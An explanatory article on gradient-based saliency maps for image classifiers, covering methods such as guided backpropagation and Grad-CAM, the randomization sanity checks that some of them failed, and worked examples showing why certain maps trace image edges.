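# Gradient saliency maps under test: what randomization and manipulation experiments refuted and what survived

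## What is a gradient saliency map, and how is one computed?

A saliency map is a picture that scores each input feature of a machine-learning model, usually each pixel of an image, by its importance to one of the model's outputs. A gradient saliency map takes these scores from the gradient, the list of derivatives that measure how fast the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. In 2013, researchers applied the technique to neural networks that classify photographs, hoping to see which parts of a photograph had led a network to its answer. The map takes little computation and requires no change to the network.

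Many variants followed, most of them designed to make the pictures cleaner. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups tested how closely the pictures depended on the networks behind them, and the results varied widely between methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that replacing a network's weights with random numbers changed the plain gradient map but hardly changed the map from guided backpropagation, a popular variant. The two methods differ in a single rule for passing numbers backwards through a network.

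### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, and outputs one score per class. Most of the early work on saliency maps for images concerned convolutional networks, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe as a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters across the output of the layer below and sends the results through rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace each number z with max(z, 0), so positive numbers stay unchanged and negative ones become zero. Some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called max-pooling. The top layers combine the results into one number per class, the logit, and a final softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that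 add up to one.

The numbers inside the filters are the network's weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the error on labelled examples, which requires the derivative of the error with respect to every weight. The backpropagation algorithm computes these derivatives by starting at the output and applying the chain rule layer by layer. The same calculation can continue down to the pixels. If S(x) is the logit of one chosen class at the image x, the gradient is the list of derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, one for each input number xᵢ. A value of 3 means that a tiny increase in xᵢ raises the logit by three times that amount, and a value of −1 means that the same increase lowers the logit by an equal amount.

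Applying the chain rule at a ReLU leaves the derivative unchanged if the unit's input was positive during the forward pass, and sets it to zero otherwise.

### The plain gradient map

The idea predates its use on deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed the gradient of the class probability as an "explanation vector" for a single prediction. For classifiers that output no probability, they fitted a smooth approximation and used its gradient instead. In a test on handwritten digits, the vector for an image of a two marked the strokes to add or erase to make the classifier call it an eight.

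Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to a deep network that they had trained at Oxford on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w shows directly how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but in the neighbourhood of one particular image x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

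S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀.

The gradient thus takes the place of the weights. To turn it into a picture they dropped the signs and, at each pixel, kept the largest of the three colour values:

M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S/∂x(i, j, c)|,

where i and j are the row and column and c is the colour channel. One backward pass produces the whole map.

They also measured how well such maps locate objects. They used each map to pick out likely object and background pixels, extended these regions with a colour-segmentation program, and drew a box around the resulting object. This gave an error of 46.4 percent on the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. The winner, which had been trained on the task, reached 29.9 percent. Their own entry from the year before, also trained with object locations, had reached 50.0 percent on the same data. The plain gradient map therefore carries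 information about where an object is, although the segmentation program also contributed to the result. Even a map that correctly locates a dog may not show which of the dog's features the network used.

The choice of which output to differentiate matters. Baehrens and colleagues used a class's probability, while Simonyan and colleagues used its logit. Simonyan and colleagues explained this choice when describing a related technique, which generates an image that maximises a class's score. They noted that a class's probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall, whereas the logit concerns that class alone.

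A second choice is whether to keep the gradient's signs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggested this was because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can produce gradients of opposite sign, though both are evidence for "ball". But the sign is informative in a dataset of digits that are always white on black.

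A related method, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the score. But the multiplication also puts the image itself into the map. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with the value zero is always zero in the map, so if zero encodes black, the map for a correctly recognised black ball will not show the ball. A sharp edge in the photograph can also appear in the product where the gradient has no edge.

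### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus built the DeconvNet to find what pattern in an image had made a particular internal unit respond. It runs the network's layers in reverse, starting with that unit's activation and setting all others in the same layer to zero. It then repeats three operations on the way back to the image. It undoes max-pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been, using positions recorded on the forward pass, then applies a ReLU to the result, and finally applies the layer's own filters, flipped.

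Simonyan and colleagues compared this procedure with backpropagation and found the two equivalent at every step except the ReLU. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined the two ReLU rules into a third and named it guided backpropagation. Let z be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and R the signal that arrives at it from above on the way back. The rules are:

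- Plain gradient: pass R on if z > 0; otherwise send zero.
- DeconvNet: pass R on if R > 0; otherwise send zero.
- Guided backpropagation: pass R on if both z > 0 and R > 0; otherwise send zero.

Springenberg and colleagues made the change because their network had no max-pooling. The DeconvNet therefore had no recorded max positions to use, and it failed to give recognisable pictures of what the higher layers responded to. Guided backpropagation gave sharp ones. They blocked negative signals because these come from units that lower the activation under study, and they wanted to show what raises it.

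Both methods are forms of modified backpropagation, which replaces the true gradient with another rule for passing scores backwards. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this, describing the result as "an imputed version" of a gradient. A value in a guided backpropagation map does not give the rate at which the logit would change with that pixel, as a value in a plain gradient map does, so other evidence is needed to show that it explains the network.

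### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The network has two classes, with logits s = h₁ − 2h₂ and t = 2h₁ − h₂. At the input (2, 1), the hidden units are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, so s = 1 and t = 5, and the network predicts the second class.

Both units are on, so the true gradient passes through both. For s, the signal at h₁ is 1 and the signal at h₂ is −2. The first unit has input weights (1, 1) and the second has (1, −1), so the gradient of s is 1·(1, 1) − 2·(1, −1) = (−1, 3). The same steps for t give 2·(1, 1) − 1·(1, −1) = (1, 3). Raising x₁ therefore lowers the logit of the first class and raises that of the second.

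Guided backpropagation removes the negative signal at h₂ in both cases, leaving 1·(1, 1) = (1, 1) for s and 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2) for t. Software rescales a map before displaying it, so the two maps look identical on screen.

| Method | Map for s | Map for t |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, signs kept | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (−2, 3) | (2, 3) |
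| DeconvNet | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

In the second row, absolute values also hide the difference between the classes, but only because of the numbers chosen here. If t were 3h₁ − h₂, its gradient would be (2, 4), which differs from (1, 3) with or without signs. Guided backpropagation would give (3, 3), which is still the same picture. It produces that picture for every class with a positive weight on h₁ and a negative weight on h₂, whatever their sizes.

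DeconvNet agrees with guided backpropagation at (2, 1) only because both units are on. At (1, 2), h₂ is off. For a third class with logit h₁ + h₂, the gradient and guided backpropagation both give (1, 1) there, but DeconvNet still passes the signal through h₂ and gives (2, 0).

The network also shows that a saliency map depends on whether the gradient is taken of a logit or a probability. At (2, 1) the softmax gives the second class a probability of about 0.98, and the gradient of that probability is roughly (0.035, 0). The derivative with respect to x₂, which was the largest for both logits, is now zero because raising x₂ raises the two logits equally and leaves the probability unchanged. Each map is correct for the quantity used to compute it, but a reader who does not know which quantity that was can draw the wrong conclusion.

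Real networks behave much like the toy one. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave a photograph of a tabby cat to VGG-16, a standard trained classifier, and computed maps for the top class and for other classes picked at random. The plain gradient map changed greatly from class to class, but the maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same.

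### Saturation and noise

The best-known weakness of the plain gradient map is saturation. The gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in the input, so the map can miss a feature that contributes a lot to the output. For example, the output of the one-input model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the map gives the feature no importance, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

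Baehrens and colleagues had already encountered this problem, since their explanation vector is zero in the middle of a cluster of examples, where the class probability peaks. They proposed using second derivatives, which can identify the input that matters but give no direction, and they conceded that this also fails where the function is completely flat. Probabilities are especially prone to saturation because a confident classifier's probabilities are close to 1, where they can hardly change. Adebayo and colleagues list gradient times input among the methods that can address saturation, but in the one-input model above it still gives 2 times 0, which is 0. Integrated gradients uses a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between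 the two.

The other common complaint is that plain gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov and colleagues, working at Google, gave an explanation. They added to a photograph a disturbance too small for a person to notice, moved along the line between the two images in small steps, and recorded the derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every image on the line correctly, while the derivatives swung sharply. If the gradient at a point is this unstable, an average over nearby points should be more meaningful. SmoothGrad computes one:

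SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n,

where M is the gradient map and each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well for them, and beyond about 50 samples the picture hardly changed. In the toy network, a little noise around (2, 1) leaves both units on, so SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient. Close to the line x₁ = x₂ the noise would switch h₂ on in some copies and off in others, and the result would be a blend of two gradients.

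The averaged gradient explains a slightly different function from the original model. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, but averaging absolute values does not give the gradient of any such model. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the permitted range, and that these copies add noise of their own, as much as 12.62 percent by the paper's estimate.

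Smilkov and colleagues also raised a more basic doubt themselves, that the scattered pixels might accurately show how the network decides. They had no ground truth to check this against, and judged the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images, looking at how well the bright areas fell on the object. A method that removes specks always does well by that standard, whether or not the specks reflected the network's decision.

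### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass early. The last convolutional layer of a network still preserves the layout of the image, on a coarse grid, and its units respond to fairly abstract things such as parts of objects. Each filter in that layer produces one grid of activations, called a feature map. Call the k-th one Aₖ. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each feature map by averaging the gradient of the logit over the Z positions of the grid:

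αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all i and j.

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and removes negative values:

L = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aₖ), summed over all k.

The final ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. Without it, the map sometimes highlighted other objects too. In VGG-16 the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph and displays as a blurry coloured patch.

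A coarse Grad-CAM map can show where a cat is but not that its stripes matter. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map, and called the product Guided Grad-CAM. They showed crowd workers maps of images with two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers answered correctly 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with guided backpropagation alone. Grad-CAM makes the product depend on the class, but all the fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes one class from another.

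### What people hoped to do with the maps

Researchers hoped to use visualizations to debug models, and Zeiler and Fergus did this with DeconvNet. Their pictures of a leading classifier showed artefacts in the second layer, which they traced to the large steps the first layer's filters took across the image. They shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, halved the step, and got a more accurate network.

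Saliency maps were also used to expose shortcuts, which are features that happen to go with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on images from the same source but reached only 82 percent accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM maps showed high scores on faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the classifier was relying on gender. The evidence for this came from counting the training images and retraining the classifier. In the original training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90 percent.

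The stakes were highest in medicine and drug research. Nie and colleagues cite tumour diagnosis as one reason why a black box is no longer acceptable, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a system for ultrasound images that already included guided backpropagation. The most careful early example comes from Baehrens and colleagues, who trained a model to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations and examined its gradients on 4,512 test compounds. Of ten substructures known to tend to make a molecule mutagenic, nine had mostly positive gradients. All five substructures known to counteract the effect had negative gradients. The gradients also reproduced the known exception that steroids are immune to one of the harmful groups.

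### Faithful and plausible explanations

All these uses assume that the map reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property faithfulness. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and an explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with no explanation than with a convincing one that has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction.

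They argue that people therefore cannot test faithfulness by looking at a map, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the map. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not work either, as their hypothetical system shows. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would perform better, even though the highlights were chosen at random.

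By this standard, much of the early evidence for saliency maps was evidence of plausibility. In one study by Selvaraju and colleagues, 54 crowd workers compared maps from a stronger and a weaker classifier that had both given the correct answer, and rated the stronger classifier as more reliable. This result is useful but has the same form as the punctuation example. In a separate test that didn't rely on human opinion, the researchers covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with each map. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. This order supports their conclusion that their maps were more faithful than earlier ones, but even the highest correlation is low.

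Jacovi and Goldberg call for measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and on which kinds of input, rather than dismissing any method that is not perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find inputs where the two disagree.

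## What did the randomization tests do, and which maps failed?

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a prediction looks like, so researchers cannot test a map by comparing it with the correct one. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues instead changed the network and checked whether the map changed too. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

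### The logic of the test

A saliency method produces a map E(f, x) for network f and image x. Network f′ has the same layers as f but random weights. If E(f, x) and E(f′, x) are nearly the same, the map cannot help anyone tell f from f′. It is then useless for debugging, which aims to tell working weights from broken ones.

Adebayo and colleagues framed this in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's output the same. Every explanation method has some, but a user can safely reject a method if one of its invariances conflicts with the task. In their example, a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses. Those maps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

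A map that ignores the network's weights is no use for debugging, but a map that passes the randomization test by responding to them can still be wrong. A program that fed the weights into a random-number generator and displayed the resulting noise would pass. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the test as a minimum requirement. They also think it would be too strict to require a random network's map to contain no information. A convolutional network with random filters and a trained linear layer on top can classify about 4 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing among 1,000 classes. Some structure in the map is therefore acceptable, as long as the map depends strongly on the network.

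### Three randomization procedures

In cascading randomization, the researchers replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the map, then did the same for each layer below in turn until no trained weights were left. They randomized their largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. The first step alone ruins the classifier, because a random top layer turns whatever the lower layers detected into meaningless logits. A map that explains the classification should therefore change at the first step.

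They repeated the cascade on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). Some were convolutional and others were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer below. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

A cascade cannot show which layer a map depends on, because a change at the tenth step could come from randomizing the tenth block alone or from randomizing it together with the nine above. The second procedure therefore randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

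For the label randomization test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images in MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a three might carry the label seven. They then trained a new network until it classified more than 95 percent of those images as labelled. A network can do this only by memorizing the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. The researchers computed maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels. The test complements the cascade, which randomizes weights, by comparing two fully trained networks, only one of which has learned anything about what digits or clothes look like.

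### Measuring whether two maps are alike

The researchers used four measures of similarity. Two are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank their pixels by score and is about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. One version ranks the signed scores, and the other ranks their absolute values.

Whether the comparison uses signed scores or absolute values can decide the result. For example, a map of four pixels might have scores of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomization and 4, 3, −2 and −1 after it. The absolute values don't change, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, the second pixel moves from last place to second and the third moves from second place to last, so the rank correlation is only 0.2. A display that shows strength but hides sign would look the same for both maps.

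The other two measures are meant for natural photographs, and the researchers used them only on ImageNet. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures within small windows. The other measure uses a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) to capture the direction of edges. It divides each map into cells, records in a histogram the directions in which the values change most steeply, and correlates the histograms of the two maps. To check the scale, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and all four measures came out within 0.002 of zero.

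Before comparing maps, they rescaled each one to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledged that this hides some properties, such as integrated gradients scores adding up to a meaningful total, but argued that these properties don't affect how people perceive the map. Later researchers have been more selective about the measures they use. *Playing the network backward* (2026), a paper on a new attribution method, uses the rank correlation with absolute values and the HOG measure but omits SSIM, on the grounds that similarity scores can stay deceptively high after randomization.

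### Which maps changed

The table gives the results as the researchers first published them. They later corrected the cascade result for guided backpropagation.

| Method | Weights randomized from the top down | Training labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input | Outline remains, signed correlation falls to about zero | Signs change, outline remains |
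| Integrated gradients | Outline remains, signed correlation falls to about zero | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores as positive |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Digit still visible |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The results were similar when they randomized one layer at a time. The maps from the two failing methods barely changed, whichever layer they chose. This shared failure is to be expected, because Guided Grad-CAM is built from guided backpropagation.

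Grad-CAM passed, although its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were among the highest of all the methods, close to those of the two that failed. The judgment that it passed is based on the other measures and on the visible change in the maps.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still recognisable after the researchers had randomized several blocks, largely because both methods multiply by the image itself. SSIM, the HOG measure and the rank correlation with absolute values all reflected this resemblance to the original maps. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, and on Inception v3 the curves for both methods coincided with that of the plain gradient, so by that measure all three were equally sensitive to the weights.

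The label randomization test split the methods in a similar way. When the network had been trained on shuffled labels, integrated gradients and gradient times input still produced zero-shaped maps for a handwritten zero, although many of the signs had changed. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where background pixels have the value 0. The researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

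Later summaries disagree about these two methods. Sarpong and Commey list both as passing both tests, while Mucsányi and colleagues call them "not so convincing". The data give some support to each reading. There is evidence that the signed scores depend on the weights, but someone looking at a picture of the absolute values could miss that the network had been completely randomized.

SmoothGrad's result also varies with the setting, so a pass on one network is weak evidence about another. Its maps changed substantially in the 2018 label test, and Mucsányi and colleagues judge that it passed the cascade too, though they describe the final map as a noisy edge detector. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a crop-disease classifier, reports a less favourable result on 40 images of apple leaves. With a random top layer, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad.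 SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.81 when the last block of filters was also random, and fell to 0.32 or below only when the randomization went deeper.

### The correction to guided backpropagation

The claim that guided backpropagation did not change at all was too strong. A conference reviewer of the manuscript by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, so it should have been zero wherever Grad-CAM was zero. The reviewer also thought the manuscript described guided backpropagation incorrectly and asked whether the implementation was correct.

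Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later got different maps for guided backpropagation in *When Explanations Lie* and confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug had kept the maps of both guided methods identical even when the early layers were random. In an erratum published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues withdrew the claim of complete invariance. They wrote that guided backpropagation ignores the weights of the higher layers, but that randomizing the lower layers distorts its map. Even so, the map from a fully random network closely resembles the input image. They considered their overall findings unchanged.

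The corrected result is still a failure, because the higher layers turn the detected patterns into a decision about the class. Sixt and colleagues provided independent support by running the cascade on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16. They found that guided backpropagation gave the same map after they randomized the last layer. ResNet-50, a deeper network with a different design, showed the same division between methods that reacted and methods that did not. Most other forms of modified backpropagation they tried also failed, including DeconvNet and common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output score down through the layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

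Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), a group that included three of the original researchers, repeated the cascade on VGG-16 in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They again found that guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and several related methods were insensitive to the higher layers.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a classical image-processing program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a neural network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector on three photographs and compared the results with saliency maps from Inception v3. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge pictures. Guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had changed least under randomization, produced the closest matches as measured by SSIM.

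The comparison explains how such a map could persuade people for years. In a photograph of a single bird, the strongest edges often belong to the bird. A viewer who knows that the network labeled the image "bird" sees the bird's outline and assumes it shows the reason for that label. An edge detector would produce the outline whatever the label, because it doesn't use the network.

However, a map that looks like an edge picture may still depend on the model. One reviewer pointed out that trained networks do use edges, so a faithful map might well show them. Another noted that the maps were only somewhat similar to the edge pictures and that the remaining differences could reflect the model. The comparison is good evidence against judging maps by eye, but the case against guided backpropagation depends on the randomization experiments.

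People may also overlook a broken network even when its saliency map changes. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. Participants firmly rejected a model with a random top layer, usually because it predicted the wrong breeds and rarely because of the maps. The researchers cautioned that people might rely more on maps when they could not recognise a wrong answer themselves.

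### What the authors and their reviewers concluded

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), drew broader conclusions. It reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations, and counted the plain gradient among the methods that stayed fairly consistent. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, published a reply. The full paper addressed their concerns, added the label randomization test, and separated the methods that passed from those that failed.

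Adebayo and colleagues call the failing methods inadequate for tasks that are sensitive to the model or the data, such as debugging a model, finding outliers, or explaining what relationship between inputs and outputs the model has learned. They allow one exception, which is that a map that ignores the weights could be useful for a task where knowledge of the network's architecture is enough. Such a map may still reflect the architecture, since even an untrained convolutional network responds to images in a structured way. They do not claim that the plain gradient or Grad-CAM gives correct explanations, and they describe the work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

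NeurIPS selected the paper by Adebayo and colleagues for a spotlight presentation, though its three published reviews were mixed. One reviewer gave it a 7 for its novelty and potential impact, but would not have strongly opposed rejecting it, because the experiments and presentation had flaws. This reviewer also observed that the tests can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones, so designing methods to pass them would not advance the field very far. A second reviewer rated the paper marginally below acceptance, mainly because it described similarities it could have measured and did too little to explain its results.

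The third reviewer asked which methods the authors would recommend. The final paper states which ones passed and failed but recommends none. This reviewer raised the score to 8 after the authors added more methods and some ImageNet results, but still wanted a fuller discussion of the label randomization test. The features that help a network memorize an image with a random label might also help a network classify it with the true label, in which case a faithful map could look similar for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later made a related objection, arguing that the choice of tasks had confounded the results.

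## Why do some maps ignore the weights and trace edges?

The backward pass that produces a saliency map depends on the unit being explained, such as the logit for "cat", and on a record of the forward pass. This record contains masks (which ReLUs were on) and switches (which position had the largest value in each max-pooling window). In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the unit or the record determines the map. They kept the record from one photograph and explained the most active unit, then another unit at random, then a random positive mixture of all the units. The maps from DeconvNet and from a method with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation barely changed, especially when the backward pass began near the top of the network. They reported the same for the plain gradient map.

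That last result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that the plain gradient map changes greatly from class to class. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared a few pictures by eye, while Nie and colleagues also measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between maps for two random classes, averaged over 10,000 images. The gradients for two classes pass through the same open ReLUs, so they can be large in the same part of the photograph and still differ at each pixel. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the true class with maps for a random class and found an SSIM very close to 1 for the methods that ignore the later layers, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

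The record of the forward pass contains a lot of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct an image from a classifier's output, with masks, switches or both from this record as additional input. The error with both was 15 percent lower than with switches alone and 46 percent lower than with masks alone. A map built mostly from this record will resemble the photograph regardless of how the network classified it.

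### Edges from a single filter

Adebayo and colleagues show how the masks can trace edges in a network with only one filter. The network slides a 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The same thing happens in one dimension with a filter (w₁, w₂, w₃). Each pixel belongs to at most three windows, and it affects the output only through the windows whose units are on. The gradient at pixel i is therefore

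∂S/∂xᵢ = aᵢw₁ + aᵢ₋₁w₂ + aᵢ₋₂w₃,

where aᵢ is 1 if the unit whose window starts at pixel i is on, and 0 if it is off. The brightness of the pixel does not appear in the formula. It matters only by helping to decide which units are on.

Take the signal (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), a dark area next to a bright one, and the filter (1, −2, 0.5).

| Window | Pixel values | Filter output | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
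| Pixels 1–3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Off |
| Pixels 2–4 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | On |
| Pixels 3–5 | (0, 1, 1) | −1.5 | Off |
| Pixels 4–6 | (1, 1, 1) | −0.5 | Off |

Only the second unit is on, so the gradient is (0, 1, −2, 0.5, 0, 0), a copy of the filter at pixels 2 to 4. It is zero except around the edge. Reducing the bright pixels from 1 to 0.1 leaves the same unit on and gives the same gradient, so a faint edge produces as strong a mark as a high-contrast one.

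The gradient can also be nonzero in flat areas. With the opposite filter, (−1, 2, −0.5), and a longer signal, the gradient is 0 on the dark side, −1 and 1 at the edge, and 0.5 at every pixel further into the bright side. In both cases the map is uniform where the image is uniform and changes at the edge. Most random filters would mark the same edge, though with different values, because the image determines where the edge is. By contrast, the gradient of a linear model with random weights is pure noise.

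This example explains why even a correct gradient can look like an edge picture, but it cannot explain why guided backpropagation failed the weight randomization test while the plain gradient passed. The network adds up its units with equal weight, so the signal arriving at every ReLU on the backward pass is 1. Guided backpropagation therefore has no negative signals to remove, so the two methods give identical maps. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle might apply to stacked layers, but when Nie and colleagues gave the much deeper VGG-16 random weights, its plain gradient map was noise.

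### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input and integrated gradients bring the image into the map more directly, by multiplying by it. Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect without a network. They drew two random vectors, u and v, to stand in for gradients, and multiplied ImageNet photographs by each, pixel by pixel. The image dominated both products, even when u and v differed drastically.

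Let x = (0, 0, 1, 5) be a four-pixel image, with u = (0.7, −1.2, 0.4, −0.9) and v = (−0.3, 0.8, −1.1, 0.6). Multiplying x by u and by v, pixel by pixel, gives (0, 0, 0.4, −4.5) and (0, 0, −1.1, 3). If a display drops the signs, both maps show two black pixels, a dim one and a bright one, just like x. The rank correlation between the products' absolute values is 1, although it is only −0.2 for the absolute values of u and v. With signs kept, the rank correlation between the products is −1.

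More generally, if each gradient value gᵢ is an independent random number from the same distribution, the average size of the product is

E|xᵢgᵢ| = |xᵢ| · E|gᵢ|.

The second factor is the same for every pixel, so the average map of absolute values is a rescaled copy of the image. This explains why the outline survived the cascade but the signed correlation did not.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) also attributes the failure of integrated gradients on images to the multiplier, which does not depend on the model's parameters. It extends this explanation to gradient times input and DeepLIFT. The multiplication cannot explain the failure of guided backpropagation, which never multiplies by the image.

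### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns its input when the network is random. Their network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Call the i-th filter wᵢ, the j-th patch of the image yⱼ, and the weight that connects this filter at this patch to the chosen logit Vᵢⱼ. The guided backpropagation map is

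G(x) = (1/Z) · Σⱼ Σᵢ max(Vᵢⱼ, 0) · wᵢ · [wᵢ·yⱼ > 0],

where the bracket is 1 if the filter fires on the patch and 0 otherwise, Z rescales the result, and the sum over j puts each patch back in its place. The theorem states that if all weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and N is sufficiently large, then G(x) ≈ x for every logit.

The proof looks at one patch y at a time. Random filters point in all directions with equal probability, so about half of them have a positive product with y and fire. Each of these filters has a component along y and a component at right angles to it. The right-angle components cancel in the average because they point every way. The components along y are all positive, since otherwise the filter would not have fired, so they add up. Averaged over all N filters, with the silent ones counting as zero, the result is

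(c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖,

where c is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖y‖ is the length of the patch as a vector. This is a multiple of the patch itself.

For example, if the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the patch is (2, 0), the first two filters fire, and their sum is (2, 0), which matches the patch. The recovery is crude with so few filters, and the patch (2, 1) also gives (2, 0). Adding filters that point in directions between these four makes the recovery finer.

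Each filter is then multiplied by the signal passed back from the layers above. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals, whose average is positive, so the patch remains in the map. The plain gradient keeps both positive and negative signals, which average to zero, so the patch cancels and only random fluctuation remains. DeconvNet also keeps only the positive signals, but it sends them through every filter, including those that did not fire. The average of all the filters is zero, so the patch cancels here too.

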